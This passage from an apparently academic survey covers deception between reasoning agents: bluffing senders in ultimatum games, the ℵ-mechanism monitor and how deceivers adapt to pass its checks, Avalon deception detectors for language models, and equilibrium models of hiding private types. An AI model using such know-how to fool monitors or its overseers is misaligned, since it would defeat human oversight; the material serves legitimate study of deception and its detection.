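| 0.3 | Over 99.9% | 59% | 30% |
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% | 91% | 34% |

The more predictable the threshold senders are, the smaller the opening offer a sender needs to pass as random. At T = 0.01, the setting in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing*, an opening offer of 0.1 is enough, and the level 1 senders there opened with between 0.1 and 0.4. At T = 1, the receiver can learn little from any opening offer. These figures assume that a threshold sender may open with 0, but the two versions of the ℵ-IPOMDP paper differ on whether it may. If it may not, the 91% becomes 80%.

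Alon and colleagues explain the sharp cut that follows by the fact that a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so no sequence of offers is atypical of one. This is only part of the explanation, because Bayes' rule compares how likely the offers are under each type, and threshold senders favour low offers. At T = 0.1, if the sender follows its opening offer of 0.5 with repeated offers of 0.1, all accepted, the belief that it is random falls from 91% to 81%, 58% and then 32%. At T = 0.01 the belief doesn't fall, because a threshold sender would have offered 0 instead.

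In Alon and colleagues' simulation, "random" stayed the receiver's leading hypothesis in all 12 rounds. A sender that can simulate the receiver's updates can ensure this while giving up little. For example, the two threshold senders never raise an offer the receiver has just accepted, so a single small raise after an acceptance rules out both.

### What counts as deception here

Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive only if it meets four conditions:

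- It earns the deceiver at least as much as any other policy.
- For at least part of the game, the victim considers a false type at least as likely as the true one.
- The false belief changes what the victim does, to the victim's cost and the deceiver's benefit.
- The deceiver reasons at a higher level than the victim.

The study estimates the victim's loss from the gap between the reward it expected and the reward it got. An exact measure would compare the victim's choices with those of an agent that reasons deeply enough to see through the bluff, but the victim cannot make that comparison. The low-threshold deceiver kept on average 40% more than the victim expected, and the high-threshold deceiver kept 70% more.

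A made-up run shows how the gap arises. If the sender offers 0.5 once and 0.1 eleven times, and the receiver accepts every offer, the sender keeps 10.4 of the 12 units. The receiver gets 1.6, though it expected about 6 because it thought the sender was random.

Alon and colleagues also describe the level 0 receiver's strategic rejections as deceptive, because they lead threshold senders to offer more. This is a loose use of the word, since a level −1 sender has no beliefs about the receiver that could be false.

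### Detecting a mismatch without explaining it

The level 0 receiver cannot tell from Bayesian inference alone that the sender's true type is missing from its list. Alon and colleagues compare the situation to a parasite that looks like an ant and sneaks into the nest to steal food. The guards may not know what it is, but they could notice that it feasts instead of working.

Their ℵ-mechanism adds the missing warning. After every round, the receiver runs two checks on each type on its list and permanently removes any type that fails either one.

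One check asks whether the offers are typical of the type. For a type whose offers don't depend on what has happened so far, the receiver can compare how often each offer has appeared with how often it should:

|observed frequency − expected frequency| ≤ δ × expected frequency

This test is very demanding in a short game. With δ = 0.3, a random sender cannot pass after 12 rounds, because it would have to have made each of the 11 offers exactly once. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ change with the round. The formula also does not suit threshold senders, whose offers shift with every answer.

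In the ultimatum game, the receiver tests the offers with file compression instead. It simulates 200 sequences of offers for each type, adding one offer to each sequence per round. It compresses the simulated sequences and the real one with gzip, an ordinary compression program, and records how much each shrinks. A type passes if the compression ratio of the real offers lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios. A long run of identical offers shrinks too much to pass as random.

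The other check compares the receiver's total reward so far with the totals it would expect if the sender were of the given type. The receiver again simulates 200 games, and the type passes if the real total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals. This catches a sender whose offers are varied but all low.

In the same made-up run, with ω = 0.1, the opening offer of 0.5 gives the receiver far more than a threshold sender's opening would, so the receiver rules out both threshold types in round 1. By round 4 the receiver's total is 0.8. Fewer than 4% of random senders would have given so little, so the receiver rules out "random" too and has no types left. The high opening offer that misled the Bayesian inference also led the receiver to rule out the types that could have explained the low offers.

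With no types left, the receiver stops using its beliefs and switches to a fixed response, the ℵ-policy. In the ultimatum game this is a grim trigger, so the receiver rejects every offer for the rest of the game. The receiver loses whatever the sender would still have offered, but the sender loses more.

### What the threat achieves

The grim trigger is meant to deter deception. Alon and colleagues let the deceptive sender know how the mechanism works and when it will activate, so the sender can plan around it. The sender cannot talk the receiver out of the punishment, because the receiver has committed to the rule in advance.

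In the simulations, level 1 senders still posed as random players, but they had to imitate them more closely. They varied their offers to pass the compression check and raised some to keep the receiver's total reward plausible. Alon and colleagues found that, with δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The two senders reacted differently, probably because they stood to gain different amounts from imitating a random sender. A truly random sender gives away half the money on average. Imitating one perfectly leaves the high-threshold sender with 0.5, which it values at zero, so it gains nothing. It engaged with the receiver only when the checks were lenient. The low-threshold sender still gains about 0.4 per round from a perfect imitation. It continued until the checks would have forced it to make unprofitable offers, then set off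 the alarm and ended the bargaining.

Alon and colleagues see this adaptation as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The mechanism makes the ruse less profitable, but they acknowledge that it doesn't make the deceiver reveal its type and even encourages it to find a new ruse.

A lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the receiver is better off, because both sides lose when the bargaining ends early. The simulations covered five values of δ and five of ω. The receiver gets a "sucker payoff" of about 0.1 per round without the defence, while its average with the defence against threshold deceivers ranged from almost nothing to almost 0.5. Some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half, and no setting was best against every sender.

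### False alarms

Strict settings also hurt the receiver when the sender really is random. The mechanism flags the sender's randomness as fake, and the receiver refuses offers it should have accepted. The receiver gains nothing by refusing, because a random sender, unlike a threshold deceiver, can't respond to the threat by offering more.

The design of the reward check makes such errors likely. Under the published algorithm, a genuinely random sender's total falls outside the permitted band in any given round with a probability of roughly 2ω. That is about 60% at ω = 0.3, the setting behind the 40% result, and the receiver never reinstates a type it has ruled out. One passage in the paper says that small values of ω narrow the band, but the algorithm and the results for random senders both imply that large values do.

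The check has an upper limit too, so an unusually generous sender can trigger it. Alon and colleagues note that one could drop the upper limit, but that a sender may be generous as part of a ruse that ends in a last-minute betrayal. They also suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a graded measure of fit. If the two sides could communicate, the receiver could warn the sender before retaliating.

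Because of strict nesting, opponents simpler than those on the receiver's list can also fail every check. The alarm doesn't show whether a partner reasons more deeply or less deeply, yet the receiver treats both kinds of partner as threats.

### The row and column game

In the ultimatum game, both players can gain. Alon and colleagues also tested the mechanism in a simple zero-sum game that shows a bluff, a counter-bluff and a defence. The game starts with a random choice between two payoff matrices, and the chosen matrix applies for all 12 rounds. In each round, one player picks a row while the other picks a column. The row player wins the number in the chosen cell, and the column player loses the same amount.

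| Matrix | Row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| G1 | Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| G2 | Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| G2 | Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which matrix is being used, but the column player never does. Neither sees any payoffs until the end, so the column player can learn about the matrix only from the row player's choices.

Suppose the matrix is G1 and the row player knows it. A level −1 row player assumes that the column player picks at random. Top then has an expected payoff of (4 + 0 + 2)/3 = 2 and Bottom 2/3, so it plays Top. In G2 the values are reversed, so it would play Bottom. A level 0 column player can therefore infer the matrix from the row player's first move. After seeing Top, it concludes that the matrix is G1 and picks Middle, which gives the row player 0.

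A level 1 row player starts with Bottom instead. The column player infers G2 and picks Left, expecting to lose nothing, but in G1 it loses 4. The average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points, where the largest possible gap in one round is 8. (The paper's prose swaps Left and Middle, but its matrices give these payoffs.)

A level 2 column player expects this bluff. It takes Bottom as a sign of G1 and picks Right, which wins it 2 points. The level 1 row player has no model of an opponent who sees through the bluff, so it attributes the choice of Right to softmax noise. It still thinks the column player believes in G2 and keeps losing 2 points per round.

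The ℵ-mechanism can help the row player here. The reward check doesn't work because the payoffs are hidden, but the typical-behaviour check fires because a level 0 column player would hardly ever pick Right. In a zero-sum game, the ℵ-policy is minimax, which chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In G1, Top never yields less than 0, while Bottom can lose 2, so the row player switches to Top. An honest level −1 player would have played Top from the start. The column player's best reply is Middle, and both players get 0.

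Here the defence protects a deceptive agent from a deceptive opponent that reasons more deeply and has outwitted it. Once the agent notices that it cannot understand its opponent, its safest option is to stop bluffing.

### When the observer reasons too deeply

A receiver could also protect itself by reasoning more deeply. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing* tested a level 2 receiver in the same 12-round game, and it recognised that the level 1 sender was faking randomness. A receiver with no minimum demand also bluffed in return by rejecting low offers as though it would accept nothing below 0.35, which led the high-threshold sender to offer more. The sender still earned more than the receiver, since it never had to offer more than 0.4, but its advantage shrank.

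The level 2 receiver did worse with simpler partners. It expects level 1 senders to pretend to be random, so it needs more evidence before it accepts that a sender really is random. This took five rounds on average, compared with two for a level 0 receiver. In an earlier pilot with ten rounds, the delay was enough to cost the receiver money.

The heavier losses in the main simulations came from level −1 threshold senders. These open with an offer of 0, which a level 1 sender pretending to be random would not do. The level 2 receiver considers only level 1 senders and the random sender, so it concludes that the sender is random and accepts most of its offers. The threshold sender would raise its offers only if the receiver rejected them, but the receiver never rejects often enough to discover this, so the offers stay low. A level 0 receiver would have pushed the high-threshold sender's offers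 up to an even split.

*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing* presents these results as a possible mechanism for paranoia, which psychologists have often linked to a deficit in theory of mind rather than an excess. It gives the example of a friend who doesn't wave back. The simple explanation is that they didn't see you. A more elaborate one is that they chose to ignore you, and a still more elaborate one is that they followed you to that street to upset you.

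Paranoia explains the five-round delay well, because the receiver suspects a trick where there is none. It explains the larger loss less well, because there the receiver is too passive rather than too suspicious, and mistakes a sender it could influence for one it couldn't. Both errors come from the receiver having the wrong list of sender types.

The result also depends on how noisy the agents are. When the researchers raised the softmax temperature from 0.01 to 1, the level 2 receiver stopped treating random offers as a trick and instead attributed them to a low-threshold level 1 sender whose choices were noisy. In these simulations, then, the receiver becomes suspicious only when the sender's behaviour is ambiguous and the receiver believes the ambiguity is intentional.

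As a remedy, the paper suggests letting the receiver consider several levels at once, which takes more computation. It also proposes an experiment in which people play the receiver against computer senders of different levels. It predicts that people with high paranoia will reason too deeply about simple senders but do as well as anyone else against deceptive ones.

Alon summarizes this line of research in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* and names how deeply an agent should reason as the main open problem. An agent needs to match its depth of reasoning to its opponent and the situation, and the next step is to find out which cues should prompt it to reason more or less deeply.

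### Detectors that learn from examples

The ℵ-mechanism needs a precise model of how each ordinary type behaves, and nobody has such a model for conversation. Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar monitor could flag language-model output that does not fit its context, but they did not build one. Other researchers have trained detectors on examples of deception instead.

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, to play an investigator for Avalon, a party game in which two of the five players secretly work against the other three. Language models wrote the dialogue for most of the paper's 250 games, following tactics that the researchers had assigned, such as half-truths or reverse accusations. The investigator had to judge what each player believed and, for strong suspects, what they wanted others to believe.

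The best version of the detector named exactly the two hidden opponents in 18 of 25 new games, up from 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 18 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16, though 25 games are too few to separate scores this close. On 20 games between human players, training improved the detector's round-by-round assessments, but its final answers improved less consistently. It identified exactly the right players in 20% to 47% of games, depending on the training method, compared with 20% or 40% for the untrained model, depending on the prompt.

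Saad and colleagues had to supply their detector with examples of deceivers, which the ℵ-mechanism does not require. But their detector can identify a suspect and a motive, while the ℵ-mechanism can detect only that no known type fits. They have not tested the detector on deception outside Avalon.

*Playing Along* (2026) is about how to respond to a deceiver rather than how to spot one. Its defender learns to steer an attacker's beliefs while appearing to cooperate, much as the level 2 receiver bluffed back at the sender. The attacker already knows which answers are possible, because otherwise the defender could win with any lie the attacker couldn't check. The defender treats everyone as hostile, so the system would need a separate classifier to tell hostile users from harmless ones. If that classifier raised a false alarm, the system would deceive an innocent user.

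### How much depends on the random type

Like the fruit buyer's bluff, the sender's disguise is unprompted but relies on an accurate model of the observer, which the researchers supplied. It also works only because the receiver's list includes a harmless type that the receiver doesn't try to bargain with. Alon and colleagues point out that a deceiver could pose as any type that the receiver treats more favourably than the deceiver's own, not only as a random player.

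How well the disguise works also depends on how common the receiver thinks the harmless type is. In the worked example, the receiver initially gave "random" a probability of one third, and an opening of 0.5 raised this to 91%. If it had thought only one sender in a hundred was random, the same opening would have raised its belief to 18%. A sender would then need more high offers to establish the disguise, and would have fewer rounds left to profit from it.

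The tests of the defence assume that the receiver's list of sender types is missing only deeper reasoners. Outside a simulation, the ℵ-mechanism would raise the same alarm if behaviour failed to match expectations because the receiver started with the wrong probabilities, or because the sender had tastes that nobody thought of. The threat also deters only senders who can foresee it. A sender who doesn't know about the checks will set them off by accident, and then both sides lose the rest of the game.

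## Equilibrium theory: what remains when both sides understand the whole game

In the simulated games, at least one agent always had a wrong model of the other. Game theorists usually start by ruling that out. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player is a level above the other. Each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither would gain by changing strategy even if it knew exactly how the other plays.

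If the observed agent has a private type, its strategy specifies what it would do as each type, often with some randomness. In equilibrium the observer knows this strategy, so Bayes' rule gives it beliefs that are right on average. When it is 75% sure of a type, it is right 75% of the time. The observed agent cannot systematically fool the observer, but it can still choose actions that reveal very little.

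### Using private knowledge or hiding it

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked on this problem in the 1960s, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) presents one of their basic examples. A fair coin selects game A or game B, and two players then repeat that game many times. Only the row player knows which game it is. The column player loses whatever the row player wins.

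| Game | Row | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Top | 1 | 0 |
| A | Bottom | 0 | 0 |
| B | Top | 0 | 0 |
| B | Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Both players see each other's moves, but the column player sees no payoffs during play. The row player is the observed agent, and its type is the cell that gives it a payoff.

If the row player uses its knowledge openly, it plays Top in A and Bottom in B. In round 1 the column player can only guess, so the row player earns 1/2 on average. But that first move reveals which game they are playing, so from then on the column player picks Right in A and Left in B, and the row player earns nothing.

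The row player could instead ignore what it knows and choose between Top and Bottom by coin toss in every round. If the column player picks Left, the row player wins only when the game is A and the coin toss gives Top, which has a probability of 1/4. If the column player picks Right, the row player can win only in game B, again with a probability of 1/4. The column player learns nothing, so the row player keeps earning an average of 1/4 per round.

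Over n rounds, open use earns 1/2 in total and hiding earns n/4. The two tie at two rounds, and hiding earns more in any longer game, such as 3/4 against 1/2 over three rounds. The row player does better still by hiding its knowledge until the last round and using it then, when the column player can no longer respond. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, calculated the best possible results for up to five rounds. The table gives averages per round, with their payoffs divided by ten to match the example.

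| Rounds | Open use | Hiding throughout | Hiding until the last round | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.321 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.307 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With four or five rounds, the row player gains slightly by revealing a little before the end.

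The column player should keep watching the row player's moves, even though it learns almost nothing from them. If it ignored them, the row player could safely use its knowledge every round and earn at least 1/2 per round. Watching forces the row player to hide what it knows, which halves the column player's loss.

### The same game played by levels

Agents at finite levels play this game very differently, for example in the two-round version where agents never make mistakes and the column player guesses at random in round 1.

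| Row player | Column player | Row player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Level −1, opens with the move that can pay | Level 0, takes the opening at face value | 0.5 |
| Level 1, opens with the wrong move | Level 0, takes the opening at face value | 1 |
| Level 1, opens with the wrong move | Level 2, reads the opening in reverse | 0 |
| Level 3, opens with the move that can pay | Level 2, reads the opening in reverse | 1.5 |
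| Level 3, opens with the move that can pay | Level 4, takes the opening at face value | 0.5 |

The level 4 column player acts just like the level 0 one, so the cycle repeats and deeper reasoning never reaches a stable strategy. The row player's equilibrium strategy is to toss a coin in round 1 and use its knowledge of the game in round 2. This earns 0.75 against every column player in the table, because the opening move doesn't depend on the game and so no interpretation of it can help the column player. The row player gives up the chance of earning 1.5, but it doesn't have to guess how deeply its opponent reasons.

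Reasoning level by level sometimes leads to an equilibrium. For example, the pooling of level 3 fruit buyers is an equilibrium if the seller would respond to an orange choice by setting a high enough price for oranges.

### How much to reveal

Hiding everything isn't always best. Aumann and Maschler's general result starts from u(p), the amount the row player can earn per round if it hides its knowledge and the column player assigns probability p to game A. In the example, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when the column player considers the two games equally likely and 0 when it is certain which one is being played.

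The row player can also shift the column player's belief by making some moves more often in one game than in the other. It can produce any set of beliefs whose average, weighted by how often each one arises, equals the starting belief. It can then hide again and earn u at the new belief. Its best plan therefore maximizes the weighted average of u.

On a graph, this amounts to stretching a string over the curve of u and reading off the string's height at the starting belief. If the curve is a single hill, as p(1 − p) is, the string lies along it and the row player loses money by revealing anything. Where the curve dips, the string passes above it, and the row player gains by revealing enough to move the belief to one side of the dip or the other.

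Aumann and Maschler proved that in a long game, the informed player can do almost no better on average than to reveal some, all or none of its information at the start and then play as if it knew no more than the observer. The proof in Renault relies on a limit to how much a Bayesian observer's belief can move. If the observer starts at 50%, its belief can move by at most 5 percentage points per round on average over 100 rounds, and this limit shrinks as the game gets longer. So in nearly all rounds of a long game, the informed player must act almost as if it had no private information. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the formula for what the informed player can guarantee to a wider class of payoffs than long-run averages.

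The curve for the row and column game, in which Alon and colleagues tested their alarm, has a dip. If the row player fully reveals or fully hides which game is being played, it can guarantee itself only 0 per round in the long run. Its best strategy is to pick one row at the start and keep playing it, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in G1 and 1/4 in G2. After seeing Top, the column player believes there is a 75% chance that the game is G1, and it then loses at least 1 per round on average whichever column it chooses. After seeing Bottom, it believes there is a 75% chance that the game is G2, and it again loses at least 1 per round on average.

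In one game out of four, this strategy lowers the column player's belief in the true matrix from 50% to 25%. In the other three, it raises that belief to 75%, so the average rises to 62.5%. The row player therefore sometimes misleads the column player but informs it on average. The level 1 bluffer in the same game could win more per round, but only against an opponent that assumed its moves were honest.

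*Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) describes a practical consequence of such results. If the informed player has *I* possible types, it never needs to randomise among more than *I* actions at a time, so much larger games can be solved.

### When private knowledge goes out of date

The row player hides its type because the column player could use that information for the rest of the game. If the type changes, the information loses its value. *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* (Bressaud and Quas, 2014) studies the same two games when the active game stays the same after each round with probability p and otherwise switches.

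At p = 1/2, the game is drawn afresh every round, so the row player can use its knowledge freely and earns 1/2 per round. At p = 1, the game never changes and the row player again earns 1/4. For p between 1/2 and 2/3, it earns p/(4p − 1) per round, which is about 0.43 at p = 0.6.

In that range, the row player fully exploits the game the column player thinks less likely and partly hides the one it thinks more likely. Suppose the column player thinks game A is 60% likely. In game B, the row player always makes the move that can yield a payoff. In game A, it makes that move only two-thirds of the time. The column player then loses 0.4 on average, whichever column it chooses. Bressaud and Quas prove that this strategy remains the best up to p of about 0.719 and no longer is by about 0.733, so even this small game has no simple solution over the full range.

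A related pattern appears in continuous time. *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Milzman and Maity, 2026) studies games in which two players steer a moving system and one has a type worth concealing. It shows that this player's equilibrium behaviour splits into a phase of pooling, which hides the type, and a phase of open play. The main remaining problem is when to switch. In the paper's pursuit and evasion example, the best time to switch was partway through the game, so a period of deception had measurable value.

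### Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

These games have the same structure as inferring a hostile subject's preferences. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) made the connection explicit. In the earlier cooperative IRL, a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows. Zhang and colleagues instead gave the players opposing interests, to represent an attacker and the defender of a computer network.

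Formally, N-CIRL is a zero-sum Markov game with one-sided incomplete information. In a Markov game, the next state depends only on the current state and the players' actions. N-CIRL starts with a state s and an intent θ drawn from a probability distribution that both sides know. Only the attacker sees θ, which stays fixed. In each round, the attacker chooses an action a and the defender simultaneously chooses an action d. Both then see each other's actions and the new state s′. The attacker earns R(s, a, d, s′; θ), and the defender loses the same amount. Neither sees these rewards during play.

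The attacker knows everything the defender knows, so it can calculate the defender's belief b. This spares both sides an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. The value of the game satisfies a recursion:

v(s, b) = max over π_A, min over π_D, of E[R(s, a, d, s′; θ)] + γ·E[v(s′, b′)]

b′(θ) ∝ π_A(a | s, θ) × b(θ)

Here π_A and π_D are the two sides' probabilities of each action in the current round, and γ discounts later rounds. The attacker weighs its immediate reward against the value of continuing with a better-informed defender. It has to plan an action for every intent it might have had, because the defender's new belief depends on what attackers with other intents would have done. The formula needs no separate bonus for disguise, because the continuation value already includes its benefit.

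The defender cannot use the recursion to choose actions, because updating b requires the attacker's strategy, which the defender doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the defender solve a different problem, the dual game, in which the attacker chooses its own intent θ and receives a reward ζ(θ) for that choice in addition to its usual rewards. The defender looks for the strategy that minimizes the highest total reward the attacker can get.

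The defender tracks a list of payoffs, one for each intent, instead of a belief. Solving one round also gives the next list for each action the attacker might take, so the defender only has to observe which action occurs and never has to estimate what the attacker wants. The method still depends on the prior. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2025) describes the same method in continuous time, where the dual solution carries over to the original game if the starting payoffs match the slope of the game's value at the prior.

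### A thief, a guard and a network

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of adapting with a thief who robs twice, choosing a museum or a gallery each time. Robbing the museum is worth 2/3 and robbing the gallery 1/3, or half as much if the guard is there. A guard who has learned from old records that thieves prefer the gallery waits there both times, so the thief robs the museum twice and gets 4/3. An adaptive guard tosses a coin to choose where to wait the first time, sees the thief go to the museum, and guards the museum the second time. The thief gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 on average.

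But this thief acts honestly, and it could gain more by bluffing. If it robs the gallery first, it gains 1/4 on average. The guard then waits at the gallery, and the thief takes 2/3 from the museum, for a total of 11/12. The adaptive guard in the example is therefore a level 0 observer, and the strategies are not an equilibrium of the two-visit game. Even so, this guard loses less to a bluffing thief than the guard with the old records loses to an honest one.

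The main experiment used attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder can take through a network. The researchers generated 20 random graphs for each size from 6 to 10 nodes and gave the attacker one of 10 possible intents. In each round the attacker attempted exploits while the defender chose which ones to block. An unblocked exploit succeeded 80% of the time. The largest graphs had 64 states and 676 possible actions for each side.

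Attackers earned less on average against N-CIRL defenders than against defenders who used multi-agent IRL. The latter inferred an intent from earlier attacks and played the equilibrium strategy for it, although the current attacker's intent was generally different. Zhang and colleagues believe N-CIRL did better because an attacker eventually has to stop pretending and pursue its real goal.

That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The multi-agent IRL defenders could not correct their mistake during the attack, so any defender that could learn during the attack might have beaten them. To measure the benefit of anticipating deception, the researchers would have needed a third defender that updates its beliefs during the attack but assumes no action is deceptive.

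### Feints against a partly naive opponent

Systematic deception is again possible in equilibrium if some players may be naive. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models the Allies' decision to feint at Calais and land in Normandy in 1944. The attacker sends a message about where it will land, which does not itself affect payoffs, and then both sides choose a location. The deception is about the attacker's intentions rather than its preferences.

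In a 2001 presentation of the model, Crawford sets the value of an undefended landing at 1.4 for Calais, the easier target, and 1 for Normandy. A defended landing earns 0. If both sides are fully rational and know it, the defender ignores the message, so the attacker gains nothing by lying. The attacker chooses Calais 42% of the time and earns 0.58 on average.

Crawford then adds players who reason a fixed number of steps. The simplest attackers tell the truth, and the simplest defenders believe them. Attackers who reason one step further lie to the believers, and defenders who expect lies assume the opposite of what they hear. After another step, attackers tell the truth again. However many steps these players reason, each defender either believes the message or assumes its opposite, and each attacker either tells the truth or lies but lands at Calais in both cases.

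Sophisticated players know how common each kind of player is. In an invented population, 45% of defenders are believers, 15% are inverters and 40% are sophisticated, while 20% of attackers are truth-tellers, 60% are liars and 20% are sophisticated. A sophisticated attacker announces Calais and lands in Normandy. This works against believers and sophisticated defenders, and earns 0.85 on average. If the attacker announced Normandy and landed at Calais, only believers would leave Calais open, and it would earn an average of 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63.

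The sophisticated defender understands the trick but still defends Calais when it hears "Calais". The message is equally likely to come from a truth-teller or a sophisticated liar, and the defender's expected loss is 0.5 if it defends Calais and 0.7 if it defends Normandy.

The feint doesn't work in every population. If believers are three times as common as inverters, and liars three times as common as truth-tellers, the feint is an equilibrium when believers make up less than 58% of defenders and sophisticated players less than 26% of attackers. With more believers than that, sophisticated attackers announce Normandy and land at Calais. If sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, their strategies cancel out the gains from fooling naive players, and everybody earns what they would have earned if there were no naive players.

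Crawford's naive players resemble agents with strict nesting, because each responds to one fixed idea of the other side. His sophisticated players are closer to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's agents, which can consider opponents from several levels at once. But Crawford's sophisticated players also allow for opponents as sophisticated as themselves, which no finite-level agent can do. Allowing for such opponents protects the sophisticated defender from the level 2 seller's error of reading an honest choice as a slip. The defender can still lose to a lie even though it has judged the odds correctly.

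Crawford also describes how deception can occur in equilibrium without naive players. In Hendricks and McAfee's model of the same landings, both sides are fully rational, but the attacker has to commit real forces to a feint, and the defender sees only a noisy signal of where those forces are. Every equilibrium then includes some misrepresentation that sometimes succeeds.

### What both sides must already know

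Jacquemet and Koessler note that in zero-sum games, equilibrium strategies are also the ones that protect a player best in the worst case, so the players don't need to coordinate on one equilibrium among several. An observer who plays such a strategy limits its average loss against any opponent, including one who reasons more deeply than it does.

The guarantee depends on a correct description of the game. The N-CIRL defender needs a list of every possible intent and the probability of each, and has to know that the attacker knows them too. The analysis does not cover an attacker whose intent is not on the list. *Inception* (2024), which studies attackers who fake their preferences, points out that equilibria of this kind are very sensitive to the players' beliefs, and that a victim cannot use these equilibria without knowing something concrete about the attacker's rewards.

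The description of the game must also specify whether the players' interests conflict. According to Bergerault and colleagues, the set of rewards that would explain an expert's behaviour does not determine whether a game is collaborative or competitive. An observer who wrongly assumes a zero-sum game will treat a helpful partner's signals as attempts to mislead.

Equilibrium analysis also doesn't explain how the players arrive at their strategies. Renault notes that the column player can compute its beliefs only if it knows the row player's strategy, which it has no way to learn in a first encounter. Crawford makes a similar objection to standard models of D-Day, because they require both sides to know each other's finely balanced odds in an event that happened only once. The problem is worse outside zero-sum games, where there can be several equilibria with different payoffs, and a player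 who follows one while its partner follows another loses the guarantee.

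## Theorems on leaders who learn from a follower's responses

An observer can try to learn what another agent wants by acting and watching how it responds. Game theorists study this in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees the commitment before responding. If the leader knows the follower's payoffs, it can predict every response and choose its commitment accordingly. Otherwise, the leader can act as the observer, trying several commitments and inferring the payoffs from the follower's responses.

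In the following example, the leader commits to U or D without randomising, and the follower responds with L or R. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| Leader | Follower answers L | Follower answers R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |

An honest follower always answers L. The leader finds that U earns it 3 and D earns it 2, so it settles on U and the follower earns 1 per round. Suppose the follower instead answers R whenever the leader plays U. The leader now finds that U earns it nothing, so it settles on D, and the follower earns 3 per round.

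This lie lowers the follower's payoff by 1 each time the leader tries U. If the leader tries each option once and then settles on one, an honest follower earns T + 2 over T rounds and a lying one earns 3T − 3. Lying therefore earns more in any game of at least three rounds.

The leader makes the same mistake as a level 0 observer by assuming that each response is the one the follower likes best in that round. Researchers still design learning methods on this assumption. In *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation*, Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh (2025) let a leader offer payments to learn how a follower weighs several goals. They prove that one of their policies eventually finds the best offer, but the proof assumes that the follower judges each offer on its immediate merits.

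### Posing as another type

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a follower who behaves throughout as if it were a different type. The leader knows the possible types and how common each one is. In the paper's main example, a defender patrols one of two conservation areas and a poacher raids one. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B.

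| Patrolled area | Raided area | Defender | Type A poacher | Type B poacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against an honest type A, the defender does best by patrolling area 1 three-quarters of the time. The poacher then expects 0 from either area. The usual assumption is that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, since the leader can make that choice strictly better for the follower with a tiny change to its strategy. The poacher therefore raids area 1, and the defender earns 0.5. Against an honest type B, the defender splits its time evenly and earns 0.

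A type A poacher that behaves like type B faces the even split, raids area 1 and earns 1 instead of 0. The defender earns 0 whichever type it meets.

The defender can respond by committing to a policy, a menu that fixes in advance which strategy it will use for each type it infers. The best menu here keeps both patrol plans, except that when the defender infers type B, it patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that a type B poacher prefers area 2. This lowers the defender's payoff against a real type B by about 0.005. A type A poacher pretending to be type B now has to raid area 2 as well, for a payoff of −1/3, so it prefers to be honest. The defender averages 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if all poachers were honest without this change.

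This remedy works only if the poacher keeps pretending after the defender has finished learning. A type A poacher who posed as type B and then raided area 1 would still earn almost 1. Gan and colleagues leave the case of followers who stop pretending to future work. The policy also deters followers only if they know about it, as with the grim trigger in repeated bargaining.

Finding the best menu is computationally hard in general: unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee the leader much more than 1/n of the best achievable payoff when there are n follower types, even if the follower has only three actions. A simple algorithm that focuses on a single type guarantees 1/n. The problem becomes efficiently solvable if the leader may draw at random from several strategies for each inferred type and accepts only menus that make honesty optimal for every type. Requiring honesty can lower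 the leader's payoff, because a follower who poses as another type must also respond like that type, and the leader sometimes prefers that response.

Gan and colleagues construct a game in which a leader who takes a deceptive follower at face value earns almost nothing, when it could have earned 0.5. In their randomly generated games, however, the average loss was small, because some of the lies happened to help the leader. The average loss grew with the number of follower types, and it was clearer when some types' interests conflicted with the leader's more than others' did. A version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how a lie can help the leader. A leader who must either cooperate or defect outright will cooperate only if it expects the follower to do the same. A follower who pretends to like mutual cooperation, and acts accordingly, leaves both sides better off.

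### Learning nothing in security games

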